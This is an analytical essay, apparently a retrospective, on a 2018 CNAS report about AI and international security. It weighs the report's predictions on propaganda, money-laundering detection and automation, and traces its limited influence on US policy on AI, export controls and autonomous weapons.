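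On propaganda, the July report emphasises tailoring. It predicts that software will learn people's opinions and personalities from their data, write messages to suit them, and spread those messages with bots. It cites Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target political advertisements by personality. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Personalising the message made less difference than training or instructing a model to persuade. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and were also less accurate. The report was right about the danger but wrong about the mechanism, because a chatbot can persuade by arguing fluently from doubtful facts while knowing very little about the person it is talking to.

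An experiment in which people agree to talk to a chatbot also differs from a real election. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from elections around the world and judged that half, including some campaign materials, were not meant to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they argued that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They concluded that demand for misleading stories mattered more than the supply of tools. This does not rule out an effect in a close contest, since a collection of examples cannot measure how many votes they changed.

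OpenAI's October 2026 report on accounts it had banned shows more closely how states use these tools. According to The Record's account that month, Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, employed local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Officials had to deny some of the resulting stories. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or recirculated nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments, which are closest to the bots in the July report, seem to have attracted little notice. The more successful efforts relied on traditional fronts and false identities, and used AI to save labour. However, OpenAI can only see people who use its own products, and a careful propagandist could run an open model instead.

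The report also warns that cheap automated labour could strengthen authoritarian governments. It cites an estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments a year. That takes a large workforce, and a state that could automate the work would depend on fewer people's cooperation. The report also raises concerns about democracies, where a handful of platforms can promote or suppress a story whatever its source. Neither effect requires a convincing forgery, and both are hard to measure, since a ruler who shapes the news successfully may leave little visible dissent.

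### Tracing illicit money

The passage on finance is the most hopeful in the July report. Money launderers, terrorists and weapons smugglers move money through banks, and the report cites a United Nations estimate that police seize only 1 per cent of criminal funds. Banks look for the rest with fixed rules. In the United States, for example, they must report any cash transaction above $10,000. A criminal can avoid this rule by making several smaller deposits, perhaps through different people. The report proposes software that would learn to recognise this pattern, connect the people behind it and perhaps stop the money before it left the bank. It describes this as blocking wire transfers, but the $10,000 rule covers cash, so the example conflates two kinds of payment.

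Software might also find warning signs that no investigator would think of. One company discovered that customers who had changed their browser's language were more likely to be involved in a certain type of fraud. But the authors expected the main benefit to be less wasted work, citing a study in which 80 to 90 per cent of suspicious activity reporting produced nothing of value.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of better sorting. Suppose that a bank's system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 150 are useful. Software that removed half of the 850 useless alerts and none of the useful ones would leave staff with 575 to read, and the useful share would rise from 15 to about 26 per cent. If the software also discarded one useful alert in ten, staff would miss 15 real cases.

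It is difficult to teach the software which alerts are useful. Banks often do not learn what the police did with their reports, so they may have few confirmed examples of crime to train on. Where a bank has good records, the gains can be large. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its system had cut alerts at HSBC by more than 60 per cent while finding two to four times as much suspicious activity, though this is the seller's account of one very large bank. The July report expressed the hope that lower costs would let small banks in risky countries do similar checks, but those banks have less data to learn from. It also suggested that a system could learn in one country and then move to another without taking any customer's records with it, which may help these banks and would avoid some privacy laws.

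Launderers can easily evade a fixed rule because everyone knows it. A learned pattern is harder to evade because it is obscure, but they can adapt by testing it with small payments. The report does not pursue this. It also sets aside the use of AI to manipulate markets or attack a currency, which it considers closer to a cyberattack than to financial statecraft.

### From lost jobs to conflict

Forecasts of automation varied widely in 2018, partly because they measured different things. The July report cites the McKinsey Global Institute's middle estimate of 400 million jobs displaced by 2030 and high estimate of 800 million, though McKinsey also thought that only about 5 per cent of existing jobs could be automated entirely. Two Oxford researchers had estimated that 47 per cent of American workers had jobs at risk of automation by about 2030. A job that loses a third of its tasks to a machine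 may continue with different duties or lower pay, so a job at risk is not necessarily lost. The report treats as a serious possibility a "labor-light economy", in which owners of capital keep getting richer and workers gain little, and credits the idea to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" calculates which American age groups are most exposed to automation. It combines McKinsey's estimate of the share of tasks that machines could do in each sector with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the ages of workers in each sector. An age group scores highly if many of its members work in sectors with many automatable tasks. The youngest workers, aged 16 to 19 and 20 to 24, scored highest.

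The authors attributed this to young people doing more routine work. Their data cannot show that, because everyone in a sector gets the same score. A restaurant's teenage dishwasher, for example, counts the same as its 50-year-old manager. The calculation shows only which sectors young people work in. The authors cautioned that the numbers refer to tasks and that far fewer whole jobs would disappear.

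Eight years later, the evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, now writing with Chandar and Chen, reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they were describing a gap for the young in a labour market that had otherwise held up. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no drop in total employment in those occupations. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

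The American and French results fit the report's prediction about age, but the Canadian one suggests that something else may explain part of the fall. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising steeply, which discourages employers from hiring. Even if AI is responsible, the report may have been right for the wrong reason. It said that young people were vulnerable because many lacked a degree, but offered the reassurance that they still had time to get one. Language models can do much of the office work and programming that new graduates do, so a degree may offer less protection than the report suggested.

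"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" describes how job losses from automation could lead to inequality, protest and nationalism, and eventually to war. It says that labour instability on this scale led to turmoil and coups in the past, but gives no case in which automation led to a war between states. It also allows for better outcomes, including shared abundance and a disruption that ends once a new generation has trained for new jobs.

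Large job losses from AI have not yet appeared, so nobody can test how people would respond to them. Research on earlier machines supports a link from automation to nationalism. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found this pattern among voters in western Europe. Whether AI would have the same effect is unknown, because it may threaten lawyers and programmers, who have different politics and more savings than factory workers. Whether nationalism caused by automation leads to conflict between states is untested, and also depends on whom people blame. The CNAS report noted that voters in 2018 blamed immigration, outsourcing and trade with China and largely overlooked automation. Voters who blame AI companies instead would have less reason to support a quarrel with another country.

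## Influence on US national-security policy

The July report's influence on American policy is much harder to trace than that of its authors, which is easy to document. Officials who drew on the authors' work usually cited their other writing, and several of the steps the report recommended were already under way when it came out.

### Who cited it

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress, covered many of the same topics as the July report but came out in April, before the CNAS series. Kelley Sayler updated it the following January, when all three CNAS papers were available. None of the 241 footnotes in the new edition, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), cites the July report.

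The footnotes omit the July report but do cite other CNAS work. They cite Elsa Kania's 2017 study of the Chinese military more than a dozen times, along with several pieces by Scharre. On deep fakes, they cite a Military Times article from nine days after the July report and a 2017 Harvard study by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan. The warning that machines could outpace human decisions in combat comes from a paper Scharre wrote for the United Nations in 2017, and the comparison with electricity comes from a 2014 Wired article by Kevin Kelly. Congress was getting the July report's main ideas from other sources, some of them written by the report's own contributors.

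Rafael Loss made a similar selection for a September 2018 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (2018), Loss recommended the primer and the competition paper but not the July report. This was reasonable because the workshop was about nuclear deterrence and strategic stability, and the July report contains little on those subjects.

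The most important official document of the period is the *Interim Report* (2019) of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. Its 239 endnotes do not cite the July report either. The commission cites the primer on the danger of AI systems reacting to one another before people can respond, and Horowitz's May 2018 article on general-purpose technology. It credits Scharre with the idea of "red teams", which test a system by attacking it as an enemy would. The July report also recommended red teams, but the commission took the idea from Scharre's 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

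Three documents are a small sample, and officials often read things they never cite. Inside Defense, a trade publication, posted the July report for its subscribers, so people in the defence industry could have seen it. Counting citations by title is also unreliable, because the July report has the same title as the whole CNAS series, and that title differs by one word from those of the congressional briefing and Allen and Chan's study. The competition paper is easier to trace, and academic work still cites it. One example is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries.

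### What the authors recommended

The July report's recommendations take up one paragraph and the last sentence of the conclusion. The report called for a national strategy and a government-wide effort to adopt AI tools quickly. It also recommended that those tools be able to withstand deliberate manipulation and that red teams test them before use. Two weeks later, the competition paper repeated all of this, often word for word, in a list of eleven areas for action. Even if an official did act on CNAS's advice, it would be hard to tell which paper had influenced them.

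The table pairs each of the eleven areas with a related government action. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center predates the paper, and the visa fee went against the paper's advice.

| Area | What the authors wanted | A related government step |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A national plan for AI | Executive order, February 2019 |
| Research | An update of the 2016 federal research plan | New edition, June 2019 |
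| Funding | More money for security uses, and a common way to count it | AI became a separate category in federal research budgets for 2019 |
| Acquisitions | Faster adoption across government | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, June 2018 (defence only) |
| Safety | More safety research, and red teams | A few research programmes by late 2019 |
| Metrics | Tracking of AI progress abroad | Commerce Department tests of China's DeepSeek models, 2025 |
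| Education | Technical training and help for displaced workers | Executive order on AI in schools, April 2025 |
| Immigration | Rules that attract foreign experts | $100,000 fee on new H-1B skilled-worker visas, September 2025 |
| Data | Rules that balance privacy and competitiveness | Limits on bulk transfers of Americans' data to China, 2025 |
| Competition | Export limits and tighter review of foreign investment | New laws, August 2018; chip controls from October 2022 |
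| Norms | International principles for military AI | Political declaration, February 2023 |

A match in this table is weak evidence of influence, because many of the requests were broad and popular. Robert Work had called for action at the highest levels of government in November 2017. By the time the competition paper appeared, the Trump administration had held an AI summit and made AI a research priority, as the paper's authors acknowledged. The executive order of 11 February 2019 told agencies to favour AI in their research budgets, share data and computing power with researchers, and train workers, but it provided no new money. Almost any order on AI would have met a request for "a national AI strategy", so CNAS can't claim much credit for this one. The request for a common way to count spending was more specific, so that match is stronger evidence, but the new category left out defence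 and intelligence research.

### The Joint AI Center and the commission

The July report cannot have influenced the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, set up in a memo of 27 June 2018, thirteen days before the report came out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the centre had a budget of $1.75 billion over six years and was to take over Project Maven. Other parts of the department had to coordinate with it on any AI project that cost more than $15 million a year. This was close to what the authors wanted, though only for defence. The primer had appeared eight days before the memo, which is hardly long enough to prompt a decision of that size. "Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence", published four weeks after the memo, seems to have been written without knowledge of the centre,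 since it described the department as interested in working out how to integrate AI more systematically.

The proposal for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also predates the report. Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York, introduced a bill for such a commission in March 2018, and the competition paper mentions it. Congress included the commission in the annual defence act, which became law on 13 August. If CNAS had a part in this, it was probably through testimony. In January 2018 Scharre testified at a hearing on China's pursuit of new technologies, held by the House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which Stefanik chaired. But he was one of three witnesses, all from think tanks, and the timing alone doesn't show that any of them suggested a commission.

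CNAS was much better placed to influence policy once the commission began work in March 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. Both chairs of the CNAS task force had seats, Work as vice chairman and Andrew Moore as one of the other 13 members. The commission's 16 advisers included Scharre, Horowitz, Kania, Jeffrey Ding and Heather Roff. Roff had publicly objected to calling the competition an arms race. The staff also consulted well over 100 organisations, including CNAS, Lockheed Martin and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

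The interim report has much in common with the CNAS series. Its five lines of effort (research, adoption by security agencies, talent, the protection of American technology and cooperation with allies) all correspond to items on the list of eleven. The commissioners also called AI a general-purpose technology and chose to concentrate on narrow systems. They were blunter about rivalry, writing that "we are in a strategic competition" with AI at its centre. Agreement on the basics was to be expected, since many of the same people were involved in both, and it is impossible to say how much of it came from the papers and how much from the people themselves.

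In its final report, in March 2021, the commission went well beyond CNAS's list. It asked Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in making chips. The July report contains no such targets and would have been of little use to an official writing a budget.

### Foreign investment, exports and chips

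The competition paper recommended that Congress reform the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It was published on 25 July 2018, the same day the House Armed Services Committee issued its summary of the final defence bill. The act included this reform, which let the investment committee examine minority stakes that gave a foreign investor access to critical technology or sensitive data. Scharre's testimony in January is again more likely than the paper to have had an influence. The Congressional Research Service cites his testimony and that of Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation for the view that reviews of foreign investment could help protect AI.

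The same act gave the Commerce Department new authority over exports of emerging technologies. The competition paper had asked for limits on "sensitive technologies" without naming any. Choosing what to restrict was difficult because, as the paper had noted, researchers were giving much AI software away. Hardware is easier to control. In 2019 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noted that the most advanced chip-printing machines came almost entirely from the Netherlands and Japan, and that American firms held over 95 per cent of the Chinese market for several important types of AI chip. A few friendly governments could therefore cut off the supply.

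In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The remote access rule of November 2026 extends the policy to chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The competition paper supplied part of the reasoning by listing computing power among the sources of national strength. But it did not propose withholding chips from China, which became the main American policy in this area.

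### Testing before use

Policy on AI safety moved more slowly than policy on competition. In a 2019 note on safety, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence named just two government research programmes as "among the few exceptions", one on hidden flaws planted in AI models and the other on deceptive inputs. A 2012 Defense Department directive, which Scharre had helped to write, already set rules for testing autonomous weapons and required them to work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The July report's advice on robustness extended this standard to other AI tools.

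The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare argued in October 2026 that the result was a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any such requirement. The red teams in the July 2018 report would have tested tools that the government planned to use itself, and the report did not propose that officials examine private companies' products before release.

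### Authors in government

Michael Horowitz's time at the Pentagon is the firmest link between the report's authors and later policy. He joined in 2022 as director of the office for emerging capabilities policy, which led the revision of the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The new version came out on 25 January 2023. Department rules call for a review of such documents every ten years, so a revision was due whoever held the post, but his office strongly influenced its contents.

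The 2023 revision changed less than many campaigners had hoped or feared. Neither version bans autonomous weapons, but both require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The revision added the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and a working group to help with reviews. Two of the July report's authors each worked on one version of this directive, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, one six years before the report and the other nearly five years after it.

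Horowitz's office also worked with the State Department on a political declaration about the military use of AI, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems properly, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

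The competition paper devoted one sentence to norms, saying that the United States should develop them with like-minded allies. In a longer study for CNAS (2021), Horowitz and Scharre considered confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI and notifying other countries of its use. They based these measures on the shared interest of all countries in avoiding an accidental war. A year later, one of them was in a position to act on such ideas. The declaration fulfilled the 2018 recommendation, since many American allies signed it. It has done less to reduce the risk of accidental war, the aim of the 2021 study, because such a war would most likely involve countries that did not sign.

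Gregory Allen became director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and later moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. He helped run the kind of institution that the July report had called for, but he did not create it. According to CNAS, Anthony Cho advised on terrorist financing before his post at the National Security Council. That work is related to the report's passage on illicit money, but it doesn't show that the government adopted the report's proposals. Horowitz has since left the Pentagon. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a Foreign Affairs article, "What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race", that he wrote with Radha Iyengar Plumb, who had run the office that absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

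Horowitz had published a book in 2010 on how military innovations spread, so he would have been a strong candidate for his post even without the July report. The CNAS series probably kept its authors in regular contact with the officials and members of Congress who later wanted their help.

### Who pays for CNAS

Critics of CNAS object to this closeness to government. Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy calculated in 2020 that CNAS had received about $9 million from the US government and defence contractors between 2014 and 2019, more than any other leading think tank except RAND. In a 2021 report for the Revolving Door Project, Brett Heinz and Erica Jung argued that CNAS had conflicts of interest because it recommended policies from which its donors stood to profit. Applied to AI, the complaint is that arms makers and technology firms gain when US policymakers see the technology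 as a contest with China, and that these companies help fund the people who describe it that way.

CNAS publishes its donors' names, grouped by the size of their gifts. In its policy on independence, it says that it keeps sole editorial control over its work, takes no institutional positions, and leaves each author responsible for their own views.

The recommendations would have mixed effects on industry. Faster purchasing and more money for military AI would benefit contractors, but export limits reduce chipmakers' sales, and testing by red teams can delay a product. The think tank's funders also have differing interests. A current project, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, is supported by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy that has spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Even so, one of the project's stated aims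 is to assess long-term risks to American leadership in AI. Editorial control protects researchers' conclusions, but a policy on independence does little to stop donors from influencing which questions researchers ask by choosing which projects to fund.
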